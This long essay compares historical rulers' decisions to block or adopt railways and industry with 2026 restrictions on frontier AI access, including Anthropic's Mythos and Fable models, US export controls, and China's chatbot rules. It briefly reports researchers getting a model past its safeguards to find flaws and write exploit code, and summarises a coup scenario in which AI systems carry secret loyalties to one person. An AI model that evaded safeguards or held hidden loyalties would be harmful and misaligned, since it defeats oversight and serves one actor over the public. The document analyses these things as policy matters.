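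But the railways also helped to save him. The government used them to bring soldiers back from Manchuria and sent armed trains along the Trans-Siberian line to put down the rebels. Russia had also just lost a war with Japan, which could have caused a crisis even in a country with few factories. And the revolution came 44 years after emancipation, in the reign of Alexander's grandson. A ruler who cares mostly about his own lifetime would not give up railways and a better army to avoid such a distant danger. Revolutionaries did kill Alexander in 1881, but they were a small conspiracy that included many students, not the factory crowds his father's officials had feared.

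### The Habsburg Empire after 1848

The revolution of March 1848 drove Metternich into exile, and in December the emperor Ferdinand abdicated in favour of his 18-year-old nephew, Franz Joseph. Franz Joseph restored absolute rule but kept the revolution's most important economic reform, the end of peasants' compulsory labour for their lords. His government compensated the lords, removed the customs barrier between Austria and Hungary in 1851, and ended most guild restrictions in 1859.

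Acemoglu and Robinson cite 1848 alongside the Crimean War when they introduce external threats, but the 1848 revolution began among the empire's own subjects. In their model, a domestic threat lowers the ruler's incumbency advantage, which can make him either more or less willing to adopt, so the Austrian case does not test the prediction about foreign threats. The reform also seems to have made the ruler safer, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson argue that reform often erodes a ruler's advantage over his rivals. Most peasants lost interest in the revolution once they were free of their obligations, and the army could then deal with the towns.

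The economic historians David Good and John Komlos both found in the 1980s that growth did not jump after Metternich's fall, as it should have if his policies had been holding the economy back. They describe gradual growth in the western half of the empire that began well before 1848, and Komlos calculated that neither emancipation nor the customs union with Hungary made much difference to it.

### Japan from 1853

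Japan's rulers blocked a technology to protect their power, then allowed it after a foreign threat appeared. In 1609 the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers, began taking large ships away from powerful regional lords, and in 1635 they banned the lords from building any, so that no rival could assemble a navy. In July 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo (Tokyo) Bay and demanded trade. The shogun's government lifted the ban within months.

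*Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) describes what followed. The shogun ruled through about 260 domains whose lords kept their own soldiers. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought Western warships in 1863–64 and learned how far behind they were. The shogun brought in French instructors, but they trained only about 250 men before samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew him in 1868 and restored the emperor as head of state. In the new government's founding oath, the emperor declared that "knowledge shall be sought throughout the world". The lords surrendered their domains to him in 1869, and the government began replacing the domains with prefectures in 1871. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's monopoly of arms.

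Japan faced a new foreign threat 15 years before its rulers changed in 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson stress that industrialisation had begun before 1868, and they quote the historian Philip Curtin's view that the two sides in the civil war would probably have followed similar policies. This makes the threat a likelier cause of industrialisation than the change of rulers. Still, the shogun's earlier caution was not foolish, because the shogunate lost power after opening the country.

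His successors made themselves safer as they modernised. They removed the lords, who were the main threat to any central government, and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to ministers. They compensated the lords with incomes and titles and took over their domains' debts. In 1876 the government converted the samurai's hereditary stipends into bonds worth much less. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them.

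A government that decides to adopt new technology also needs the means to do so. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that a country could absorb the technologies of the Industrial Revolution only if people could read about them in their own language. They find that Japan's exports and production shifted towards the industries that could benefit from these technologies only after the government had translated a huge amount of technical knowledge into Japanese. Rulers elsewhere who wanted to adopt the technologies may have failed because their people had no technical manuals they could read.

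### The Woosung railway and China's change of policy

China faced the same foreign powers as Japan and had already lost a war to Britain in 1842. Its first working railway ran nine miles from Shanghai to Woosung (now Wusong). *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) reports that the British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. built the line without the Qing government's permission. The line opened in the summer of 1876. After negotiations with British diplomats, the government agreed to buy it, and it closed in October 1877. The governor-general, Shen Baozhen, had the track taken up and shipped to Taiwan, where it rusted.

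Shen was a reformer who had run a modern naval shipyard, so this is not a clear case of blocking. He meant to rebuild the railway in Taiwan, and *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* attributes its final destruction to the government's failure to raise money for large projects. Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads* emphasizes political and economic worries and the throne's lack of proper consent to the line. The government was defending its sovereignty when it removed a railway that foreigners had built on its territory without permission, whatever it thought of railways.

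Qing officials did object to railways in general. *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877* (2008) lists their main objections: railways would help foreign armies to advance, disturb the *feng-shui* (the favourable arrangement of the landscape), offend officials and peasants alike, and take away ordinary people's livelihoods. The first objection treats foreign threats as a reason to block railways, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson argue that such threats encourage rulers to adopt new technology. Their argument assumes that a more productive country is always harder to invade, but a railway can also help an invader.

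In their formula, the ruler with μ = 0.25, who would block a technology that raised output by a fifth, adopts it when φδ, the strength of the foreign threat, is 1.2. Adoption is then worth 0.90 to him and blocking 0.83. Suppose the railway would also let the enemy move inland quickly, raising φδ to 1.5. His chance of escaping invasion if he adopts falls from 100% to 80%, so adoption is worth only 0.72 and he blocks it. He does the same whenever adoption would raise φδ above about 1.3.

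Chinese railway policy changed in a way that fits this calculation. In 1881 a mining company near Tangshan opened a short coal tramway, and by 1888 the line reached the port of Tianjin. After a war with France in 1884–85, the government put railways under its new navy board. In 1889 the court approved a trunk line from near Beijing to Hankou on the Yangzi. The official Zhang Zhidong had recommended it partly because it lay far from the coast, where foreign navies could not reach it. Large-scale building began only after Japan defeated China in 1895. Just before that war, Japan had about 3,400 km of railway and China fewer than 500.

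### Why the same threat had different results

China tried to modernise under foreign threat through the Self-Strengthening Movement, a programme led mainly by provincial officials that built arsenals, shipyards and mines from 1861. *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters* (2025) cites estimates that industry still produced only about 3% of national income in 1933, and some economic historians find that the movement did almost nothing for private firms before 1895. The movement was largely confined to weapons and military technology. Acemoglu and Robinson's model omits this option of adopting military technology without wider industrialisation.

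Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, attribute the contrast between China and Japan to size and geography. A small state under attack gains by pooling its resources under one government. China faced Russia by land in the north-west and European navies in the south-east, and in 1874 its leading officials argued over which frontier to defend first. Directing both defences from Beijing was hard, so the court gave the provinces more power, but never enough, because it didn't trust them. Haym and Motin instead attribute the contrast to history: Japan had long been weak and its elite expected to learn from others, while China had dominated its region for centuries and its officials saw defeats as temporary setbacks.

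Either account can explain two countries, but Russia fits neither easily. It was larger than China, had several frontiers to defend and had counted as Europe's strongest land power for 40 years, yet it began sweeping reforms within five years of its defeat. Smith (1976), comparing the two Asian armies, put more weight on a lasting sense of crisis and firm central leadership. Russia had both, but these factors mostly describe a government that has already decided to reform and do less to explain why it decided to.

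The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor better explains why some rulers adopted new technology and others blocked it. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), he argues that governments back new technology when they fear foreign rivals more than trouble at home, a state he calls "creative insecurity". The Qing court was fighting the Taiping Rebellion, in which perhaps 20 million people died, when Britain and France attacked it in 1856. The court had reason to fear its subjects more than the Europeans, who wanted trade and treaties and left the dynasty on its throne.

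The dynasty's end suggests that the fear was sound. In 1911 the government nationalised several provincial railway projects and borrowed abroad to finish them. Local investors in Sichuan protested against the terms, and the government sent troops there from neighbouring Hubei. Soldiers of the new Western-style army who had remained in Hubei then mutinied, and the emperor abdicated four months later.

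### Did British and Prussian landowners adopt because they felt safe?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that British aristocrats were secure because of the House of Lords, their slow retreat through the electoral reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884, and the money many of them had outside farming. Elsewhere, they argue that Britain's elite widened the vote because it feared revolution. Rioters burned Nottingham Castle in 1831 after the Lords rejected the first reform. The two claims are compatible if the aristocracy felt sure of surviving as long as it made concessions, but that is much weaker security than in the model, where a secure ruler runs no risk.

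Shared profit explains much of why ruling groups accepted new technology, even without considering security. In Britain the owner of the land generally owned the coal beneath it, whereas on much of the Continent the crown controlled mining rights. In 1825 landowners and canal interests helped defeat the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's bill in Parliament. The company then changed its route and sold a fifth of its shares to the Marquess of Stafford, who drew the profits of the competing Bridgewater Canal, and Parliament passed the bill in 1826. Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey (1991) found a similar pattern in the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain prices high. Landowners had diversified into railways and industry, which weakened their resistance to free trade.

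Another possible explanation is that opponents were too weak to block the technology. Britain had no ruler who could refuse railways as Francis I did. Parliament decided on each line separately, so a hostile landowner could make a company route its line around his park, but he would have needed a majority in both houses to stop railways altogether.

The dates are a problem for the Prussian case. Acemoglu and Robinson think that the Junkers, the landed nobility of the eastern provinces, became secure after 1850, when they drew closer to the industrialists in the alliance known as "iron and rye". But the tariffs that sealed this alliance date from 1879, and the German states already had 5,900 km of railway in 1850. The Junkers were not obviously safe between those dates either. Liberals won a large majority in the Prussian lower house in 1861, and in 1862 King William I drafted his abdication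 before he appointed Otto von Bismarck to overcome their opposition.

Prussia's early railways owed more to the king's weakness. An 1820 law required him to consult a national assembly before taking on new state debt, and since he did not want an assembly, he left railways to private companies. When he called one in 1847 and asked it to back a loan for a line from Berlin to Königsberg, its members refused to do so unless he granted them regular meetings. Many of those who voted against the loan were landowners whose grain the line would have carried. Profit also mattered, since noble families in Silesia owned coal mines and ironworks. After 1850 Prussia's army wanted railways too, and it used them to defeat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

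A feeling of safety is therefore not the best-supported cause in either country. It may have helped, but landowners who expected to profit would have behaved the same way if they had been nervous.

### The rulers whom nobody studies

Famous cases of rulers blocking technology are a poor guide to why rulers block it, because they leave out the rulers who adopted it. Suppose 100 rulers each receive a proposal for a railway, 80 of them fear revolution, and 20 refuse. A historian who studies only the 20 who refused finds that 16 of them feared revolution and concludes that fear explains refusal. But 64 of the 80 rulers who agreed were afraid too. One ruler in five refused whether he feared revolution or not, so fear made no difference. This mistake is easy to make about Europe after 1789, when nearly every monarch feared revolution.

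Acemoglu and Robinson do better than that, because they compare countries that industrialised early with countries that did not. They still chose a handful of countries whose outcomes they knew, and they left out many autocrats who pushed technology hard. Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt from 1805 to 1848, built state cotton mills and arsenals. Napoleon III presided over much of France's railway boom in the 1850s. Porfirio Díaz, who dominated Mexico from 1876 to 1911, expanded its railways from about 650 km to nearly 20,000 km.

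Some rulers who adopted were later overthrown. Díaz fell to a revolution, as did Amanullah Khan of Afghanistan in 1929, after he had tried to modernise schools, law and dress quickly. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2002 draft describes the Ottoman sultan Selim III, who reformed his army and taxes in the 1790s because he feared Russia. In 1807 the established troops and the chief jurisconsult joined forces to depose him. These cases support the claim that adopting can lead to a ruler's overthrow, but they count against the claim that he will therefore refuse.

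### Statistics on threat and autocracy

The broadest test is Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers 20 technologies, from railways to cash machines, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. It examines why many countries adopt quickly at the same time, not which countries faced the worst threats. Milner and Solstad argue that governments worry more about falling behind when many states are strong than when one or two dominate. They measure how concentrated the world's military and industrial resources are with an index based on factors such as army size, steel output and urban population.

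When power was one standard deviation less concentrated, use of the technologies per head grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.3%. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption, not after. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which do little for a country's defence, also raised the estimate by about a fifth.

The weakness of this test is that concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so the study's more than 80,000 observations cover only 188 years in which the supposed cause could vary. Anything else that changed worldwide, such as the spread of trade or recovery from a world war, could produce the same pattern, though the result held after controlling for world wars and the Cold War. The measure closest to the threat a particular ruler faced is growth in military spending by his neighbours and the great powers. A rise of one standard deviation in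 that measure was associated with at most about 0.4 percentage points more adoption a year. This is evidence that threats matter, but the effect is small compared with what one would expect from the stories of Russia and Japan.

The Swedish case shows a motive that the figures do not. Sweden's parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. When the Crimean War broke out in 1853, Sweden stayed neutral, but the debate turned to defence and parliament soon approved a state railway network. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

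Milner and Solstad also find that democracies adopt technology faster. Each point on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy was associated with roughly 0.1 percentage points more growth in adoption a year. The gap between the two ends is therefore about 2 points, which is large compared with the average of 4.3%. Growth was about 0.7 points lower in years after a civil war. These averages combine autocracies as different as Meiji Japan and the Papal States. They also don't show whether an autocrat refused a technology or his subjects were too poor to buy it.

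A sample that could settle whether foreign threats and secure power affect rulers' choices would include every opportunity to adopt a technology, whether or not the ruler took it. For railways, it would cover every independent state in 1830, including those later conquered, because a list of modern nations would leave out states that fell after their rulers blocked railways. For each state, researchers would record when someone first proposed a line, what the ruler decided, whether the route could have been profitable and whether the government could borrow. They would score the ruler's security and the foreign danger from events before the decision, such as recent revolts, disputed successions and enemy troops on the border, without knowing whether the railway was built. Much of this information survives in archives because builders needed permission, but the archives would not include proposals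 that nobody dared to make.

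## Who restricts access to frontier AI in 2026, and on what grounds

Railways in most of Europe needed a ruler's permission, but artificial intelligence reached people before most governments had decided what to allow. The restrictions of 2026 therefore apply to a technology that more than a billion people already use. Most of these restrictions concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many limit only some of what a model can do.

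People can also get AI that no company or government can switch off. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how far these models trail the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers and sell as a service. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a closed model on public sale had reached the same score on a common index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

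If a company or government limits access to a closed model, people can probably download one about as capable three or four months later, though it may not be as good at the tasks that raised concern. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Any limit on an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication.

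### What the companies hold back

The leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Outsiders usually learn of such a model only when it goes on sale, so they cannot tell how long the company held it back or why. The company may have been testing it, been short of computers to run it on, or been keeping an advantage for itself.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but said it would not release the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. On 9 June it put a model of the same class on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had thought no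 existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic has sold its strongest models in two versions since then. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented the newest pair on 9 November. They are a single model with two sets of rules. Any paying customer can use Fable. Smaller AI systems check each request, and an older, weaker model usually answers any that look like a step towards a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Mythos goes only to organisations in security and the life sciences that have applied and passed Anthropic's checks. Access has widened over the year. In August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company built the earlier Mythos 5 into its own security product and promised to make it available through partners' tools.

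Ordinary customers lose little outside the two sensitive fields. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos scored 75.3%. The restrictions mainly affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. Anthropic deliberately sets its checks to stop many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and it set a wider margin for Fable 5, the June version, than for any earlier model. A programmer looking for security holes in his own code may therefore get the weaker model. He can apply for looser limits, but Anthropic must approve his employer.

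Anthropic says it restricts access to Mythos to prevent misuse, and its prices support this. A company profiting from scarcity would charge approved organisations more, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same prices for them as the public pays for Fable, $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent and $40 per million received.

But some of the limits also protect Anthropic from competitors. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that the June version also diverted requests connected with distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's system card for the June models also mentions safeguards on the development of frontier language models. There is a safety argument for both limits, since a copied model would lack the original's safeguards. Both would also make it harder for a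 rival to catch up, so either motive could lead to the same rule.

Chinese companies also limit what they release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights and could not filter requests afterwards. Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without publishing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It had also kept its earlier "Max" models closed while giving away smaller ones, so the likely reason is commercial, since people will pay Alibaba to run a model they cannot run themselves.

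### The American order of June 2026

Mythos also alarmed the American government. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), whose opening paragraph rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, explains that the Treasury and two security agencies set a classified threshold of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers who join the voluntary scheme give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft would have allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

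The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. An analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly have stopped a licensing scheme that Congress had not authorized. The administration finished the details of the voluntary scheme in early August but did not publish them. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the scheme covers and whether a participating company may share a model with foreign governments.

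### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government needed no new law to use export controls, which limit what Americans may sell or send abroad and can also apply to showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied these controls to both models in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported this.

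The order barred foreign nationals wherever they lived. Anthropic could not immediately check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic was then still discussing with officials how to restore access for its other Mythos partners, some of them abroad.

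The stated reason for the order was national security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. If that is right, attackers could still get everything the order denied them from other models. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials who had just heard that a safeguard had failed did not yet have those results.

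Some people think the security reason was a pretext. Anthropic had tried to insist on limits to the military use of its models, and since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very worried about Fable 5 and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The timing is consistent with this view, and so is Anthropic's account of the danger, which makes it sound slight.

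Two weeks later, though, the government limited a model from OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Defense Department for work on classified systems. A quarrel with Anthropic cannot explain that limit, but it might explain why Anthropic got a sudden legal order and OpenAI got a request.

The government also gained from the episode. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work beside their testers, and computing power for their research. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has warned that a government that vets models before release can extract concessions of this kind because it can block the company's revenue. Anthropic had been working with government testers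 for almost two years, so it might have promised much of this anyway.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI planned to put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 26 June, but first released it to only about 20 companies. OpenAI said in its announcement that the government had requested this. According to Quartz (2026), the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked for time to test the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The limit ended on 9 July, after 13 days. OpenAI objected to making the procedure permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

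White House officials deny that they approve anything. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes one of them as saying of OpenAI's wider release that "no such permission is required or granted". But CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government had begun to choose which companies got new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

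Both accounts may be literally true. No law obliged OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best product off the market. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner calls the result licensing that is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposes this administration, though Conner accepts that another government might have acted similarly against Mythos. His description of how the companies now behave seems right, since OpenAI gave up the launch it wanted, but this does not show that the restrictions had a political purpose.

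RANE, a risk consultancy, argues that such delays slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. If orders like the one in June delayed every leading American model by 19 days, the models' makers would lose roughly a fifth of their 93-day lead over Kimi, based on Raschka's figures.

### Open-weight models in Washington

The American government has not restricted open-weight models in general. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. A ban would also face legal obstacles, since Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government few legal ways to regulate these models.

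In a smaller proposal on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring only Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The proposal has no legal force. If Congress adopted it, contractors would lose access at work, but everyone else could still download the models.

Such a rule would cost its targets money. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's own price as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A contractor that sent a billion tokens and received 200 million each month would pay $4,000 a month for Kimi, $8,000 for Opus 5.5 and $16,000 for Fable 5.2.

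The chairs' stated reason is security. American AI companies would profit from losing cheap competitors, and in the model of Bridgman and colleagues, an industry that wants protection needs this kind of import ban. But the chairs also want the country to build more of its own open-weight models, which would undercut the same companies, so protection is at most part of the explanation.

### State limits on chatbots

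China's government restricts chatbots for openly political reasons. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to subvert the state. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under the technical standard that companies use to prepare for the assessment, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

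These rules have not kept AI from the Chinese public. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. They use Chinese products because China's firewall blocks the leading American ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled companies worldwide, citing national security. Chinese users would not gain access to the American products if only one side lifted its restrictions.

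Russians lack official access to the same American products mainly because the companies exclude Russia. Russian firms such as Yandex and Sber sell their own chatbots, which tend to avoid questions about the war in Ukraine.

Elsewhere governments have mostly acted against single products for short periods. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks in 2023 because of how OpenAI handled personal data. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to make sexual images of real women. Both restored it within about three weeks. Politics was plainly involved in one case, in July 2025, when a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, but not the rest of the service, because they insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

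### Voters against data centres

In the United States, voters opposed data centres in local ballots in November 2026, although the national government wants to expand them. Data centres are the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Opponents usually complain about electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model doesn't explain local votes against data centres, because its citizens always want the better technology. Olson's reasoning about small groups fits better, because a data centre's benefits go to AI users everywhere while its neighbours bear the noise and the strain on the power supply. Conner thinks the anger also expresses a wider distrust of AI. These votes don't stop anyone from using a chatbot. If one town refuses a developer, the developer can try another, just as the ribbon loom went to Basel when German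 cities banned it.

### Do any of these cases count as blocking?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory applies only if a technology was available and worth adopting, and a ruling group acted against it to keep control. The main restrictions compare as follows.

| Restriction | Who decided | Who lost access, and for how long | Stated reason | Evidence of another motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hacking and biology abilities of Mythos-class models | Anthropic | Everyone except approved organisations, since April 2026 | Misuse | Related limits on distillation also hinder rivals |
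| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Foreigners by order and all customers in practice, 19 days for Fable 5 | National security | The government's quarrel with Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Everyone except about 20 companies, 13 days | Security testing | None specific to OpenAI |
| Weights of Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Anyone who wants to run it himself, since November 2026 | None known | Revenue from selling access |
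| Chinese open-weight models in federal work | Two House chairs, as a proposal | Nobody yet | National security | American suppliers would gain |
| Unregistered public chatbots in China | Chinese government | The Chinese public, since August 2023 | Public order and state security | The rules themselves protect the political system |
| Data centres | Local voters | Nobody directly | Bills, water and pollution | Distrust of AI in general |

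Every technology in the table was available and useful enough for people to want it, so the first condition does little to distinguish the cases. The House chairs' proposal fails the second condition because it is not yet a decision. It is doubtful whether the companies' limits meet that condition, because Anthropic and Alibaba control only their own products. Neither can stop others from selling similar ones, whereas the Austrian emperor could stop every steam railway in his lands.

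The withdrawal of Fable 5 easily meets the first two conditions, because a minister ended the sale of a product that customers were already using. It does not meet the third on present evidence. Officials sorted users by nationality, not political loyalty, and readmitted American organisations first, as a government worried about foreign attackers would. Conner suggests that under secret rules a president could give new models to his own party's committee before an election and deny them to the other side. The names of the 20 companies that received GPT-5.6 first would help check for this kind of favouritism.

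If the order was instead a punishment, it was closer to a struggle for control, though not the kind the theory describes. The government and Anthropic disagreed over whether a company may limit what the armed forces do with its models. The order would then resemble China's treatment of Jack Ma after he criticised the regulators more than a king's refusal of a railway, because both states would have been disciplining a technology's owner without objecting to the public using the technology.

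China's chatbot rules meet all three conditions for the uses they forbid, and the motive is in the published text. The rules restrict the technology without blocking it. The exemptions are consistent with the stated motive, because the rules cover only services offered to the public. A factory or laboratory may run an unregistered model for its own staff but may not offer it to the public.

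## Would those who control frontier AI gain by keeping it narrow?

Most limits on frontier AI in 2026 cover a few dangerous abilities or lasted a few weeks. Whether they grow depends partly on who would gain from preventing broad deployment, in which the public and ordinary businesses can use a model's full abilities. A company that sells AI, a government whose citizens use it and a profession whose work it can do would gain and lose different things.

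### A company that sells AI

Wide use generally makes a leading AI company more powerful. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI that can do most human work, Drago and Laine (2025) expect the leading companies to sell such AI to every firm and government that wants to replace workers. The companies would then collect a payment from almost all economic activity and would want as many customers as possible.

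Holding a model back is expensive when rivals are close. Suppose a new model could earn a company $10 billion a year, and rivals will have an equally good one in three months. Keeping the model internal until then costs the company $2.5 billion in sales, and some customers who go elsewhere will not come back. In return, only its own staff can use the best model for those three months, perhaps to build the next one. Holding the model back is profitable only if the research done in that time is worth more than the lost sales.

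Arrow's replacement effect would give a monopolist another reason to wait, because sales of the new model would partly replace sales of the old one. A close rival removes this reason, since it will take the old sales anyway once it offers something better.

A company that controls frontier AI has more to gain from forbidding particular uses than from keeping its model narrow. Competitors can train cheaper models on the model's answers or use it to speed up their own research. Anthropic's Fable 5 limited both uses, whatever the reason, and few customers would miss them. A company that wanted to protect its lead would probably sell its model widely and forbid only a few uses.

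### A government whose citizens use it

Governments have more to fear from wide use. Citizens could use a capable model to organise protests, break into state computers or search public accounts for signs of corruption. AI could also enrich a government's rivals, as industry enriched merchants. Drago and Laine think that successful AI companies would have "economic power that was previously exclusive to states". But governments can control a handful of companies more easily than thousands of merchants. For example, the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market with one letter.

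Whether a technology strengthens rulers or their subjects can depend on how much it costs. Drago and Laine give an example from a 2024 study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who had bronze weapons dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power became less concentrated. Frontier models are like bronze because few organisations can afford to train one, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy them for almost nothing.

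A government can keep AI from the public and still use it to search camera footage and fly military drones. But wide use brings tax revenue and stronger industries, which police and military use cannot. A government that cared mainly about control would therefore want to keep surveillance and military tools for itself and let the public use a filtered version of AI, which is roughly China's policy.

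### Professions whose work AI can do

Doctors, lawyers and screenwriters stand to lose income more than political power, so they resemble the weavers who opposed the ribbon loom. Some have a stronger legal position because the law already reserves their work for people with a licence, and asking governments to enforce an existing rule is easier than getting a new one. But an existing law may not protect them. The Yorkshire croppers also had an old law on their side, and Parliament repealed it.

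A profession may prefer to reserve AI for its members. In August 2025 Illinois banned using AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative work. The state said it was protecting patients from unqualified chatbots. The law also protects therapists' income, and the state's association of social workers supported it.

If a profession reserves AI for its members, they still have to compete with one another. Suppose a lawyer charges £300 for a contract that takes her two hours, and AI cuts the work to half an hour. If clients could get the same contract from a chatbot for £5, she would lose the fee. If only lawyers may use AI for contracts, she could keep charging £300 until other lawyers undercut her and pushed the price towards £75. The profession would also need only a quarter as many lawyers to write the same number of contracts.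 To keep its income, it would have to limit its numbers or fix its prices as well as reserve AI for its members.

Workers can also bargain directly with employers. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Such a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Drago and Laine say unions and regulation could slow the replacement of workers, but they expect companies that replace staff to outcompete those that don't. Professions therefore have good reason to seek protection early.

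### Could rulers need people less?

Rulers who feared earlier technologies had reason to think that industry would make their subjects harder to control, because it brought rich merchants, crowded cities and educated workers. The argument that AI reverses this pattern combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

The argument begins with the claim that rulers treat people well partly because they need them. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order.

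The argument then depends on AI being able to replace these people. Drago and Laine describe companies that first stop hiring junior staff, then replace more senior employees, until a few companies have no human employees. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, planning and hacking. AI soldiers and officials could be loyal to one person. The head of a company could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and each generation of AI could pass it on to the next.

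Rulers who no longer needed people might neglect them. Drago and Laine support this claim with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in resources such as oil to have slower economic growth and worse government. A government funded by oil gains little by educating its citizens. They think AI would give governments the same incentives, only stronger, because AI does not run out and would also replace the workers an oil state still needs.

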